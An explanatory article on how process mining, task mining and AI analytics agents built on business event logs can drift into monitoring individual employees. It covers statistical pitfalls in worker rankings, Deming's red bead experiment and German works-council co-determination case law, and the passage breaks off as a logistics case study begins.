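# Process analytics agents and the monitoring of individual workers

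## How records of office processes come to show individual workers

Process analytics is the study of how work moves through an organisation, based on the records its business software keeps. An insurer may use it to find out why claims take a month, or a finance department may use it to find out why invoices sit unapproved. Such work runs through enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems such as SAP, which handle orders, invoices and stock, and customer relationship management systems such as Salesforce. These systems store a timestamped entry each time someone completes a step. The entries let the company trace an order or a payment, but they often also identify the person who completed the step. A company studying its invoicing may therefore hold, in the same table, a partial record of what each clerk did and when.

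Employers, software vendors, employee representatives and courts disagree about when studying a process becomes monitoring the people in it. Monitoring often begins through drift, the gradual use of process data to watch or rate individuals without any decision to monitor them. For example, a manager looks into a delay, traces it to one colleague, and then asks about that colleague. AI systems that answer questions about company data in plain words make drift easier because they remove most of the effort.

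### Event logs and process maps

The raw material is the event log, a table of work steps in which each row has a case number, an activity, a time and usually a user ID. Here are two claims at an invented car insurer:

| Case number | Activity | Time | User ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4711 | Create claim file | 3 March, 09:02 | U17 |
| 4711 | Verify coverage | 3 March, 09:10 | U17 |
| 4711 | Approve repair | 5 March, 09:40 | U23 |
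| 4711 | Book invoice | 12 March, 14:05 | U08 |
| 4712 | Create claim file | 3 March, 09:15 | U17 |
| 4712 | Verify coverage | 3 March, 09:27 | U17 |
| 4712 | Update claim information | 4 March, 15:10 | U31 |
| 4712 | Approve repair | 7 March, 10:27 | U23 |
| 4712 | Book invoice | 13 March, 09:30 | U08 |

Process mining software uses such a log to reconstruct how a process actually runs. The program groups the rows by case number and sorts each group by time, which gives one sequence of steps per claim. Claims with the same sequence form a variant. The table above contains two variants because claim 4712 needed an extra step. For each pair of consecutive steps, the program then counts the claims that moved directly from one to the other and averages the time between the two steps. The process map shows steps as boxes and the moves between them as arrows. In claim 4711, two days and half an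 hour pass between the coverage check and the repair approval. If thousands of claims show the same gap, the analyst has found a bottleneck.

Real logs are much larger. *Monitoring, Streamlining and Reorganizing Work with Digital Technology* (Christl, 2023) describes a demonstration by Celonis, a German vendor with an estimated 60% or more of the world market for process mining. The demonstration covers about 143,000 vehicle claims, which took 32 days to process on average. The software found 64 variants of the process. In 43,559 claims, approval of the repair came directly after the coverage check, on average two days later, while another 16,953 claims went through two additional steps. The software also compared the claims with a model of how the process should run, which is called conformance checking. It marked 20,600 claims as violations, and these took 9.4 steps on average instead of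 7.9.

None of this requires the user ID in the last column of the table. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) lists the case identifier, the activity and the timestamp as the only mandatory fields, with further fields used to drill down into the data and analyse causes and performance. But Celonis encourages customers to include the user ID when they simulate changes to a process, because it improves the time estimates, and requires it to forecast each team's workload. Christl concludes from the vendor's documentation that records with extensive personal data about workers are a very common input.

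Once the log has a user ID column, its rows can be sorted by worker instead of by case number. U17's four entries, at 09:02, 09:10, 09:15 and 09:27, then form a short record of that worker's morning on 3 March. In *Mining Resource Profiles from Event Logs*, Pika, Leyer and colleagues (2017) developed this approach into a method that uses event logs alone to profile the skills, utilisation, preferences, productivity and collaboration of teams or single employees. They tried the method on data from an Australian company and surveyed managers on how useful they found it.

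The diary is less exact than it looks because the 09:27 entry shows when U17 saved the coverage check but not when U17 began it. Pika and colleagues assumed a log with separate start and end entries for each task, which the table above lacks. A program that treats the gap between two entries as working time will include phone calls to customers, coffee breaks and server delays.

### Task mining

Event logs from ERP systems have another gap. They contain the main tasks, such as the creation of an order, but give no insight into how employees perform them, according to *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (2022). To fill this gap, vendors sell task mining software, which records and analyses what people do on their screens between the logged steps. Examples in Celonis' *What is task mining?* include checking amounts in Excel, matching receipts to invoices and spending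 ten minutes on LinkedIn to research a prospect.

To record an employee's actions on a computer, the employer installs a program that runs in the background. According to Christl's reading of the technical documentation, each record contains at least a timestamp, the type of action, the active application and the username. The employer can also record screenshots, typed text, clipboard contents, mouse positions and website addresses. One sample recording lists 13 actions in one SAP screen, one in the next screen and 13 more in a spreadsheet. Employers can limit the recording by excluding applications, keeping only the first character of typed text, or replacing the username with a scrambled code. Before the first recording, the program shows the employee a notice, whose wording the employer can set.

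Office work produces event logs as a by-product, whereas somebody has to decide to install a task-mining program. Drift toward monitoring individual workers therefore starts more easily from event logs. Once a task-mining program is running, however, its data are more useful for such monitoring, because every record includes the username, which is optional in process mining. Celonis also matches the recorded clicks to the business case. A company that does this for claim 4711 can see whether U23 had the file open during the two days before the approval, and for how long.

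### What an analytics agent does

Until recently, managers needed a specialist to get answers from process data. *Process Copilots*, by three Celonis employees (Ullrich, Lata and Seeliger), describes how specialised analysts built tailored dashboards for everybody else to read. A dashboard covers the questions that someone chose beforehand. An analyst who receives a request for a list of the slowest clerks can ask what the list is for.

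An analytics agent is an AI system that answers questions about operations by querying company data, and it may also act on the results. Celonis' *System Card* (2025) describes how the company's own product works. The language model plans how to answer the user's question with a fixed set of tools, runs one of them, checks the result, and repeats this until it has an answer, which it writes up with tables or charts. The card gives the example "What was supplier X's late payment rate last quarter?" A question about an individual clerk's late payment rate would have the same form.

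*PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that splits the work between two agents. An "Engineer" agent receives the user's question and the event log's column names, data types and some sample values. It writes a Python program to calculate the answer, because language models tend to invent figures when they calculate directly from a log. The user's own computer checks the program against a list of permitted functions and runs it. If the program fails, the agent receives the error message and tries again. An "Analyst" agent then turns the resulting tables and charts into a report. Antonov and colleagues tested the system with five questions about loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, checked the code by hand and found it correct.

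They also present PMAx as protecting privacy. Keeping the raw log on the company's machines protects the company's data from the AI provider, but it gives the employees in the log little protection from their own manager. One of the permitted functions filters the log by any column and value, so it can pick out a single worker by user ID. Small result tables, such as a ranking of eight claims handlers, go to the Analyst agent in full.

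Commercial products of this type are no longer rare. Antonov and colleagues mention products from Celonis, SAP Signavio and Apromore, and Microsoft offers a preview version. Celonis' agent has been on general sale since 2025, and the company has tried it with hundreds of users, from executives to shop-floor workers, in areas such as accounts payable and claims management.

An analyst still controls what the Celonis agent can reach, but does so before anybody uses it, by selecting the records, attributes and performance figures available to it. The platform's access rights also apply. If the analyst leaves out the user ID, the agent has no column it can use to single out a handler. When the ID is included, for one of the good reasons above, a manager can get an answer without anyone else reviewing the question first, though analysts can see afterwards how people use the agent.

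### Routes to one person's results

Individual-level analysis produces results that describe one worker or can be traced to one. The simplest way to do this is to filter the data. Microsoft documents nine tools that an AI agent can use to query process data, and one of the filters they accept restricts the data to chosen values of a column. Microsoft's examples of such columns are department, user and activity name. If a manager asks where user U23 loses time, the agent can call the tool that ranks activities by average duration, filter for U23, and return that person's steps, slowest first. Another tool lists all the values in a column with figures for each, so on a user column it produces a table of the staff.

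Software that searches for the root cause of a problem can single out an individual worker even when nobody asked about individuals. It takes a problem, such as claims that miss their deadline, and tests which properties of the claims are associated with it. In an example from Apromore's *Perform root cause analysis*, 7% of invoices of 50,000 or more miss the target, against 3% of the others. The risk increase is the difference, four percentage points, and the risk ratio is 7 divided by 3, or about 2.3. Apromore can also test how often a specific "resource", which in process mining usually means a worker, appears in a case. By default it shows only findings that cover more than 10% of cases. This excludes most individuals in a large department, but in a team of eight who share the work evenly, each person handles 12.5% of cases and so exceeds the threshold.

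Celonis' *Conformance Checker*, part of an older module that the company stopped selling in August 2025 but still maintains, ranks every value in every column of the data by default, including user IDs if the data contains them. Microsoft's version accepts only properties of a whole case and returns an error for properties of a single step, such as a user ID normally is. This restriction exists for technical reasons, however, and would still allow a field such as "responsible handler", which applies to the whole claim.

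Researchers illustrated the same path in *High-Level Event Mining* (2022), apparently without meaning to raise a question of privacy. In the paper, a travel agency wants to know which patterns in its work go together with large numbers of follow-up questions from customers. The diagram of the results shows that one employee, Jane, tends to carry out many "Report" tasks when her workload is high. Findings about individuals can also arise by chance, because a search over every value makes many comparisons. If forty handlers are equally good and a test wrongly flags one in twenty, it will flag two of them on average.

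Process data can also be joined to personnel data using only a shared key, such as the user ID. Christl lists ready-made connections from the Celonis platform to personnel systems such as Workday, and describes a demonstration for a factory paint line that shows each worker's seconds per task next to their minutes of training and weeks of experience. The stated aim may well be better training, but the same table could also be used to identify workers who are slow despite their training.

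Joining tables also undoes a common safeguard. Many companies pseudonymise their records by replacing names with codes such as U17, but the staff list can link those codes back to names. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It protects employees as well as customers, and an event log with coded user IDs normally still counts as personal data. In a small office, colleagues may know who U17 is without the staff list.

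The last route is conversation, which agents widen more than any other. *A natural language querying interface for process mining* (Barbieri, Madeira and colleagues, 2023) describes an early plain-language interface and distinguishes "contextual" questions, which make sense only in light of earlier questions and answers. Today's agents routinely handle these. A manager might ask which office is slowest, then which step delays it, then who does that step. Each question follows reasonably from the one before, and the third is about a person. The sample instructions in Microsoft's *Create a Copilot Studio agent with process mining (preview)* include suggesting follow-up analyses when relevant, but they contain no rule for questions about a named employee. How an agent should respond to such questions is disputed.

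Follow-up questions can reveal one person's figures even if the agent reports only averages. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen et al., 2021) calls this a difference attack and gives a hospital example. Someone who gets the number of patients with each disease, and then the same counts without the 32-year-olds, can work out which disease the only 32-year-old has. For an example with staff, suppose a team's 1,000 claims took 25 minutes each on average, and the 800 claims outside the Saturday shift took 24. The totals are 25,000 and 19,200 minutes, so the 200 Saturday claims took 5,800 minutes, or 29 each. If only one person works Saturdays, the manager now knows that person's Saturday average, perhaps without meaning to.

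### A correct average and a wrong ranking

Suppose that the agent has done everything right: the log is clean, the code runs and the figures are exact. The result can still be unfair to the people in it. Take an insurer where a simple claim needs 10 minutes and a complex one 40, whoever handles it. Handler A gets 80% simple claims and 20% complex ones. For handler B it is the other way round. Their averages are:

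A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes

B: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 minutes

Handlers A and B work at the same speed on simple claims and on complex ones. A averages 16 minutes per claim and B 34 because whoever distributes the claims gives B more of the complex ones. A manager who asks the agent to rank the handlers by speed will see that B takes more than twice as long as A, and that in an eight-hour day A closes 30 claims and B about 14. If they swapped queues, the ranking would reverse, and with an even mix both would average 25 minutes.

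An automated root-cause search has the same weakness. If the target is 30 minutes per claim, B misses it in 80% of cases and A in 20%. With these two handlers, the condition "handler is B" therefore has a risk ratio of 4, and the program reports it as a strong finding. It would report complexity as a stronger one, since every complex claim misses the target and no simple claim does, but only if the log has a field for complexity. Logs leave out many differences between cases, such as an angry customer, a badly translated police report or a garage that does not answer the phone. The search attributes the effects of these differences to the fields the log does contain, which often include the user ID.

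Pika and colleagues knew that workers take on tasks of different complexity, so they used a method from operations research that compares several measures of output with several measures of input, instead of relying on a single average. This helps to the extent that the measures distinguish easy work from hard work. Somebody has to design them to do that, and the agent's user may not think of it. If the insurer gives its complex claims to its most experienced handlers, as it has good reason to do, the simple ranking will put its best people at the bottom.

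### Works councils and formal employment decisions

In several European countries, B could turn to a works council before the employer introduces the software. A company's employees elect this council, which has legal rights towards the employer, in some countries also over monitoring technology. The strongest of these rights is co-determination, under which the employer may not introduce certain measures without the council's agreement or a binding ruling that replaces it.

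B may never learn of the ranking. A formal employment decision is a recorded decision about a worker's pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and it leaves something on file that the worker can contest. But a manager who has read "34 minutes" can act on it without making a formal decision. The manager may check on B more often, pass B over for an interesting project, or mention the figure in conversation, and nothing in the personnel file will connect any of this to the original question about slow claims.

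## The view that process analytics studies processes, not people

Vendors of process mining software, and many of the researchers who developed the method, would regard a speed ranking of handlers A and B as a misuse of it. They see it as a way to study cases such as claims, orders and invoices, and workers appear in the data only because somebody has to handle the cases. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that the field has long drawn from event logs, none of which describes a worker: models of the process, evidence on whether cases follow the rules, diagnoses of bottlenecks, and predictions about running cases.

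### The vendors' argument

Mimica's *Process Intelligence Is Not Employee Surveillance* (2026) states this view unusually explicitly. It argues that process intelligence, Mimica's term for working out how work flows through a company, differs from employee monitoring in purpose, scope, data handling and governance. Mimica sells task mining software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Task mining is also a harder product to defend, because it records clicks and keystrokes.

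Process analytics aims to redesign or automate a process, whereas monitoring informs performance reviews. It covers a whole team or company, and its results show patterns across many people. The recorder skips password fields and personal applications, and it stops whenever the employee pauses it. Under Mimica's governance model, the results go to process owners and automation teams, while monitoring reports go to line managers and personnel departments.

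Mimica gives the example of a hundred people working on accounts payable. If one of them copies every amount into a spreadsheet before approving an invoice, that may be a personal habit, but if seventy do it, the approval screen probably lacks something they need. The analyst wants to know that the step is common and doesn't need the workers' names, which is why vendors say a large sample matters more than any one worker.

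Monitoring would also spoil the data. Mimica quotes Doug Thompson of ClearBank, who says that people being watched follow the official procedure and avoid the shortcuts they know, even when a shortcut improves the process. Those shortcuts are what a task mining analyst hopes to find. Fluxicon's *Privacy, Security and Ethics in Process Mining* (2017) similarly warns that blaming people for mistakes leads them to hide what they do. Analysts therefore have a selfish reason not to monitor individuals, which may be more dependable than good intentions. This reason is weaker for event logs, because clerks' work creates entries whether or not they trust the analyst.

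Celonis adds that the customer decides which data to load. According to *Privacy first!*, its statement for customers, there is "no inherent need to process user information or personal data" to display a process. Christl, a critic of the company, agrees that employers can use the software without disclosing personal data in the results. According to Celonis' *Task Mining data privacy and security*, the task mining program scrambles usernames by default, and employees must tick a consent box before recording starts and can pause the recording. Celonis also advises customers to restrict access to the data when a group has fewer than five users, because replacing names with codes may not hide who they are.

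However, each of Mimica's four differences depends on a decision by the employer, which the employer can change without recording anything new. In a small department the process owner and the line manager may be the same person, so the report reaches the manager regardless of the governance plan. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule bars an employer from reusing data for an incompatible purpose, but it doesn't technically prevent the reuse. Celonis advertises task mining as a way to "measure and optimize your workforce experience and productivity", which could cover much more than redesigning a process.

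Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology state this view as a norm, writing that the analysis should be about the process "and not about work surveillance of individual employees". But they warn on the same page that process mining can reveal an employee's precise work behaviour.

### Deming and the red beads

The idea that a company should study its processes before its people is much older than process mining. Christl, drawing on the management writer Paul Harmon, traces the wider discipline of business process management to both quality control and the "scientific management" of Frederick Taylor, who timed individual workers to speed them up, so the discipline has roots in studying both processes and workers. The view that process analytics studies processes, not people, is closest to that of W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught that managers blame workers for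 results that the system produces, where the system covers the materials, tools and procedures that managers control and workers do not.

In a passage that the Deming Institute quotes from his book *Out of the Crisis*, Deming estimates that 94% of troubles and possibilities for improvement belong to the system and 6% are "special". He introduced the estimate with the words "in my experience" and was speaking of troubles in general, though people often repeat it as a claim that the system causes 94% of the variation in performance. Nobody can therefore use it to work out how much of a gap between two claims handlers is their own doing.

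Deming's better argument is a demonstration that he ran at seminars. As the accounting professor James R. Martin describes it, a box holds 800 red beads and 3,200 white ones, and six volunteers play workers whose job is to produce white beads. Each worker mixes the beads, dips in a paddle with fifty hollows, and carries it to inspectors, who count the red beads as defects. Deming, playing the manager, scolds the workers for their defects. In a paper on teaching with the experiment, Olsen quotes the lesson that it is "all too easy to blame workers for faults that belong to the system".

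If each of the 50 beads has a 20% chance of being red, a worker will draw 10 red beads on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. A worker will draw between 7 and 13 red beads on almost four days out of five. On an average day, the best and worst of six workers will differ by about 7 beads, even though all six are equally good at the job.

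Martin reproduces the counts of red beads from a seminar in Massachusetts in February 1985:

| Worker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| Pat | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Bob | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| Steve | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| Horst | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 43 |
| Dave | 9 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 37 |

Pat was the worst worker on the first day and the best on the second. The gap between best and worst was 9, 6, 7 and 5 beads on the four days, an average of 6.75, which is close to what would be expected by chance. The Deming Institute's *Red Bead Experiment* explains that Deming then plotted such results on a control chart, which usually has limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Only a result outside the limits needs a special explanation. Here the limits are about 1 and 17.4, so even Pat's 17 falls inside. A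 manager who dismissed Dick and Horst for their 43 red beads would have punished them for bad luck.

The true average need not be 10, because the beads and the hollows in the paddle differ slightly. Martin reports that the four paddles Deming used over the years averaged 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4 red beads. Suppose one worker always had the 11.3 paddle and another the 9.2 paddle. Over four days, luck would often hide the difference. Over 100 days, the standard deviation of each worker's average would shrink to 2.8 ÷ √100 = 0.28, and the gap of 2.1 beads would be unmistakable, but the paddles would have caused it. Event logs may hold thousands of entries per worker. That much data can remove the luck from a ranking, but not the effect of what the company gave each worker to work with, such as handler B's complex claims.

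The demonstration is limited because Deming designed a job in which skill and effort make no difference, whereas claims handlers differ in both. It shows that a ranking can arise among identical workers, but not that every ranking arises this way. In Deming's formula, as Robinson (2001) gives it, performance is the sum of the worker's contribution and the system's effect on that worker, so a manager who knows only the total cannot separate the two.

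People fill the gap with their own assumptions. Robinson summarises a questionnaire study in which Carson, Cardy and Dobbins asked managers and their subordinates why performance differs. Managers cited ability and motivation, while subordinates cited things such as tools and equipment. A questionnaire cannot show which side was right, but the results suggest that B and B's manager will interpret the same "34 minutes" differently.

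### Uses that need no ranking

If the system causes most of the delay, most of the possible time savings are there too. The vehicle claims in the Celonis demonstration took 32 days on average. If handlers spent three hours of that time working on each claim, cutting their working time by a tenth would save 18 minutes per claim, while removing the wait between the coverage check and the repair approval would save two days. Fluxicon's opening article on ethics, which Business Process Incubator reprinted, describes the ordinary aim of process mining as avoiding idle time rather than making people work faster. It also recommends a written charter stating what the company will not do with the results, such as evaluating employees.

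Training and automation have a similar rationale. Celonis lists the discovery of team training needs among the benefits of task mining, and Mimica wants to find repetitive steps that software could take over. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing workflows, argues that AI agents need records of real behaviour to carry out such steps reliably. It concludes that the question is now how to collect behavioural data transparently, not whether to collect it. A works council would probably want to discuss first whether the data should be collected at all. Workers may also be less enthusiastic about automation than vendors are because, as Christl points out, knowledge extracted from their combined data can make them easier to replace even if no report names them.

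Studying the process is hardest to separate from studying the person when the aim is to balance workloads. In the Australian company that Pika and colleagues studied, the number of tasks one employee completed in a week accounted for 79% of the variation in that employee's average task time, compared with only 23% for another employee. The company planned to look for ways to relieve people who slow down when overloaded, a benefit to workers that it could not have identified from a team average.

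### Performance profiles from the same field

The field's own publications contradict the claim that it studies only processes. *An Extensible Framework for Analysing Resource Behaviour Using Event Logs*, published by Pika, Wynn and colleagues in 2014, presented a way to analyse employees' behaviour, and the 2017 study extended it. Wil van der Aalst, a leading figure in process mining whom Christl lists as chief scientist at Celonis, co-wrote both.

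The Australian company's first aim was to evaluate the performance of 34 selected employees. A company representative already had opinions about who was good and wanted to check them against the data. The log covered 17,750 cases and more than 700,000 events over two years. The representative graded every activity as high, medium or low in complexity, worth five, three or one points. Pika and colleagues then divided each employee's points for the week by the best result the data showed to be possible in that role. If that best result is 100 points, someone who completes ten complex tasks, five medium ones and five simple ones earns 50 + 15 + 5 = 70 points and a score of 0.7. One employee scored between 0.4 and 0.6 in most weeks. The calculation took no account of hours worked, so a three-day week would look like a drop in performance.

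Pika and colleagues justified the work on the grounds that a manager's unaided judgement is open to prejudice. Their results give this some support, since several employees whom the company suspected of inconsistent performance turned out to be steady. They also found that sudden changes in an employee's figures usually followed a change of role and that unusual weeks often coincided with holidays, which a manager would not know from the score alone.

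Pika and colleagues asked 42 managers, most of them in finance, to rate how helpful various analyses would be on a scale from 1 to 7. Productivity scored highest of the five categories, at 6.02. The sample was small, and the managers chose to answer a questionnaire they received through LinkedIn or a list of industry contacts, so the figure is weak evidence about managers in general.

Later research gives companies a reason besides appraisal to model individual workers, which is that it can make process simulations more accurate. These simulations have usually treated everyone in a role as interchangeable. *Business Process Simulation with Differentiated Resources* (López-Pintado and Dumas, 2022) gave each worker a separate speed and working calendar, taken from the event log. The resulting simulations came closer to the real distribution of case durations and the real rhythm of work. Users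 can also test what would happen if a slower worker replaced a faster one. *AgentSimulator* (Kirchdorfer, Blümel and colleagues, 2024), a project with authors from the vendor SAP Signavio, also modelled each worker's distinct behaviour and was as accurate as the best existing methods.

Not all such research produces records about individual workers. *Mining Context Aware Resource Profiles in the Presence of Multitasking* (2022), a healthcare study, defines a profile as a group of people who do similar work. *Actor-Enriched Time Series Forecasting of Process Performance* (2025) requires data on who carried out each step, but converts it into daily counts of types of behaviour before forecasting.

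Defenders of process mining can therefore reply that individual profiles are optional, and the Australian study supports them on the technical point. Pika and colleagues prepared two versions of the log from the same data, one recording the role that performed each step and the other the employee. The same software could read both. They used the role version for one analysis and the employee version for everything else, because the company had asked about its employees. Whoever prepares the log chooses between them, and workers have a say only where a law or an agreement gives them one. Pika and colleagues warned that someone might start disciplinary action based on a narrow set of behaviours. They left for future work a feature that would let users select the types of analysis according to their country's rules.

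## The view that a tool able to monitor workers counts as monitoring

German law gives workers a say when the employer introduces the software. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the statute on works councils, requires co-determination for "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the English wording of Middel, in *Workplace surveillance in the light of employee data protection*. In 1975 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, rejected a literal reading of this rule, under which process mining software would be exempt because its makers design it to study claims and invoices. Since then, a device has needed only to be objectively suitable for monitoring, as Hornung and Lurtz (2018) note in *Musterbetriebsvereinbarung zur Implementierung von Industrie 4.0*, their model works agreement for networked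 factories. The insurer whose event log contains user IDs would therefore need its works council's agreement before connecting process mining software to it, even if no manager is interested in individual handlers.

The court reasons that technical monitoring endangers workers' personality rights, which are the constitutional protection of a person's private sphere and control over personal information. Software can collect, store and combine facts about a worker and show them to others without the worker noticing. A clerk at the insurer who knows that the system stores every approval with a name and a time cannot tell what the manager intends to do with the records. If the clerk works more cautiously because somebody might look, the records affect the clerk's work even if the manager has no interest in them.

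An employer's intentions can also change without anyone telling the staff. A law that applied only once an employer intended to monitor would miss a gradual shift towards monitoring.

The argument is weak because the effect on workers depends on what they believe, while the legal test concerns what the software can do. Some clerks have never heard of event logs and feel no pressure from them, while others fear a program that cannot identify anyone. The court's test would protect clerks who don't know about the logs, which is defensible since they can't object on their own behalf, but it would leave those with unfounded fears little except the works council's explanations.

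### What the courts count as suitable

In October 2018 the Federal Labour Court upheld a works council's right to co-determination over an employer's use of an Excel spreadsheet to record attendance. The court recognised no minimum level of interference for the right to apply. Ius Laboris' *A guide to digital technology and the works council in German workplaces* (2020), written by lawyers who advise employers, lists an Outlook calendar, a Facebook page and a Twitter account among the other tools for which courts upheld the right. The Hamburg lawyers Becker and Lessnau tell employers to involve the works council in advance whenever software relates to employees' behaviour or performance.

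By the time a dispute over Microsoft 365 reached the Federal Labour Court in March 2022, the parties were mostly arguing about which works council had to agree to the software. A local council wanted to negotiate for its own site. The court held that the general works council, which represents staff at all the company's sites, was responsible, because the employer wanted to run the package centrally and could use it to monitor employees across the company.

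A July 2024 case concerned headsets that staff in a chain of shops used to talk to each other, and on which their managers could listen in. The system recorded nothing, and SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, reports that the use of a headset could not be traced to an individual employee. The court still held that the system was suitable for monitoring, because a manager who listens can hear what employees say and do. The local works council that had asked for a ban lost anyway, because the general works council was again responsible for the matter.

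The rule also covers tools whose data is anonymised afterwards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a German company used camera images of its employees to check whether they kept a safe distance, and sent the files abroad, where staff anonymised them. A labour court found that the company had violated the works council's rights, according to the International Organisation of Employers (IOE). The same reasoning would apply to a task mining program that records an employee's clicks and scrambles the username later.

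This view has limits. In 2013 the Federal Labour Court found no right of co-determination where an employer had used Google Maps to check the distance in an employee's travel claim, because the person who made the comparison did the monitoring, not the map service. Ius Laboris finds this hard to reconcile with the later Facebook ruling, in which the court no longer required the device to collect the data automatically. Process mining software would probably meet either standard, because it gathers the entries and calculates the times itself, as does an analytics agent that answers a manager's typed question.

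The Hamburg labour court set another limit on this view in January 2024. An employer had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser, through accounts they opened themselves, and had published guidelines on its use. The works council asked the court to make the employer block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines. The court refused. The employer had not installed the program and couldn't see who used it, when or for what, so it could not monitor anyone with it. OpenAI might record the conversations, but it did not pass them to the employer. An employer could inspect the browser's history, but a works agreement already covered browsers. This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, so other courts need not follow it.

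The reasoning does little to help an employer that buys an analytics agent. The employer holds the account, connects its own records and decides who may ask what. If the event log contains user IDs, the agent can report on the claims handlers. The agent's own records can show which team leader asked which question and when, so the software is also suitable for monitoring its users.

### When the employer does not ask

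If the insurer connects process mining software to its claims system without speaking to the works council, the council can rely on the missing consent alone and does not have to prove that anyone has ranked handlers A and B. This is because the employer's decision has no effect without the council's consent, according to Haufe, a German legal publisher.

The council can ask the labour court for an injunction, an order that forbids the employer to use the software until the two sides have an agreement. In urgent cases the court can issue a provisional order first. If the insurer ignores the order, the court can fine it. The council should word its request carefully. The law firm Loschelder (2026) reports a case in which a municipal hospital operator had been under such an order since 2019 and the council later tried to enforce it. The Federal Labour Court ruled in September 2025 that the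 enforcing court must work out from the order itself exactly which act it prohibits. If an order names only "the process mining system", it might be unclear whether it covers a chat function that the vendor adds a year later.

An injunction only stops the software. To get it running, either side can call in a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers of members from the employer and the council and an impartial chair. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The court refuses to set up a committee only if the committee would obviously have no authority over the matter.

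That low threshold can produce odd results in large companies. In January 2025, the Cologne Regional Labour Court (*Landesarbeitsgericht* or LAG) considered a case about software for recording working time. Bird & Bird's *Establishment of a conciliation committee for the introduction of an IT system* explains that it was unclear whether the general works council or the council for the whole corporate group was responsible. The answer depended on technical details such as which data were on which servers, and the court left those details to the conciliation committee. According to LAG Köln's *Newsletter* (2025), two committees may then sit on the same matter, preferably under the same chair so that their decisions don't diverge.

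If the members still disagree, they vote, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. Middel explains that the committee's binding award takes the place of the agreement. The committee must weigh the business's interests against the employees', and either side can ask a court to check whether it stayed within its discretion. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* describes a case in which a works council challenged a works agreement that came out of conciliation, arguing that it lacked specific rules on data protection. The Hesse Regional Labour Court upheld the agreement because the GDPR applies anyway and gives the council no separate right to negotiate about it.

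The works council can therefore delay the introduction of such a tool but cannot finally veto it, and it normally cannot force the employer to introduce one. In 2021 the regional court in Hamm allowed a works council to demand electronic time recording against the employer's will. The law firm Noerr contrasts this decision with the Federal Labour Court's view that the council has no right of initiative. The Federal Labour Court overturned the Hamm decision in 2022 because the law already requires employers to record working time.

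### What a works agreement contains

Most disputes end in a works agreement, and these agreements tend to contain the same few clauses. The purpose clause lists what the employer may use the software for. At the insurer, it might permit searching for waiting times between the steps of a vehicle claim. Another clause lists the permitted reports, for example a process map with average times for each office. An access clause names the roles that may see the data, such as two process analysts and a system administrator. The employer also promises not to use the software to evaluate the performance or conduct of individuals.

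The last promise matters most to many works councils. Holger Schott, a works council member at the vehicle supplier ZF Wabco, told IG Metall Baden-Württemberg, the regional branch of the metalworkers' union, that the parties must rule out monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start. He was talking about robots, and said that fear of being watched changes how employees feel about a machine meant to help them.

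Some agreements allow data on individual workers but try to limit it through their other clauses. Omnilex (2017), a legal database, reproduces passages from an agreement on workload statistics for claims handlers at an insurer. The agreement limits the data to completed work, each handler's backlog and the details strictly necessary to analyse imbalances. Only the handler concerned and the managers responsible may see certain records. The Federal Labour Court still struck the scheme down in 2017 because the continuous measurement went too far. CMS's *European Court of Justice* reports that works agreements must also meet GDPR standards.

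A promise not to use the figures also has limits in court. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer and a works council cannot agree to ban evidence that would otherwise be admissible. If the insurer breaks the agreement, finds out that a handler has faked claims and dismisses the handler, the agreement alone will not keep the records out of the trial.

The list of permitted reports is especially hard to draw up for an analytics agent. The parties can attach printouts of a dashboard's charts to the agreement, but an agent can produce an unlimited number of reports. They can instead specify which columns the agent can read, which filters it can apply, and the minimum number of people each result must cover. The insurer's agreement could, for instance, keep the user ID out of the agent's data.

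The product also changes. Wedde (2020), in a legal opinion for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, points out that cloud services are replacing software that came in numbered versions and ran on the company's own servers. With numbered versions, the parties could negotiate about version 7 and meet again for version 8. A cloud vendor can add a function at any time, so the agreement needs a clause that keeps new functions switched off until the council has looked at them.

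German works councils have a statutory duty to check that employers comply with the laws and agreements that protect employees. According to LAG Köln's *Newsletter Winter 2025* (2025), the Cologne court held in July 2025 that a works council can demand reports of clock-in times that the employer has not yet generated, if the existing software can easily produce them. A council could use the same argument to ask for a list of the questions that managers have put to an agent.

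The court was stricter in January 2026, in a case about permanent access. According to Heuking's *Permanent Data Access for Local Works Councils?* (2026), two employers with 20 sites had agreed in 2018 that the local works councils could read the time-recording data whenever they liked, including absences through illness. One council used its access to compile a spreadsheet of all employees' sick days and stored it unencrypted on an internal drive. The employers cut off the access, and the central works council sued to restore it. The court rejected the claim, finding that permanent access went beyond what the councils needed and was incompatible with data protection. According to LAG Köln's *Newsletter* (2026), co-determination under no. 6 covers the introduction and use of the time-recording system, but not the councils' own access to it.

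The spreadsheet is a small example of drift among people whose job was to prevent it. The ruling also means that a works council must usually ask for information when an occasion arises, and it may not notice a forbidden question for months.

### Sensors in a logistics company

Court rulings show what a works council can demand, but not how its involvement affects a system in daily use. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling examined this in *Between control and participation* (2024), a study of algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or direct work). They followed a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees that hired an analytics firm to measure manual work. They held 16 interviews, attended two workshops and spent two days on the shop floor in 2022.

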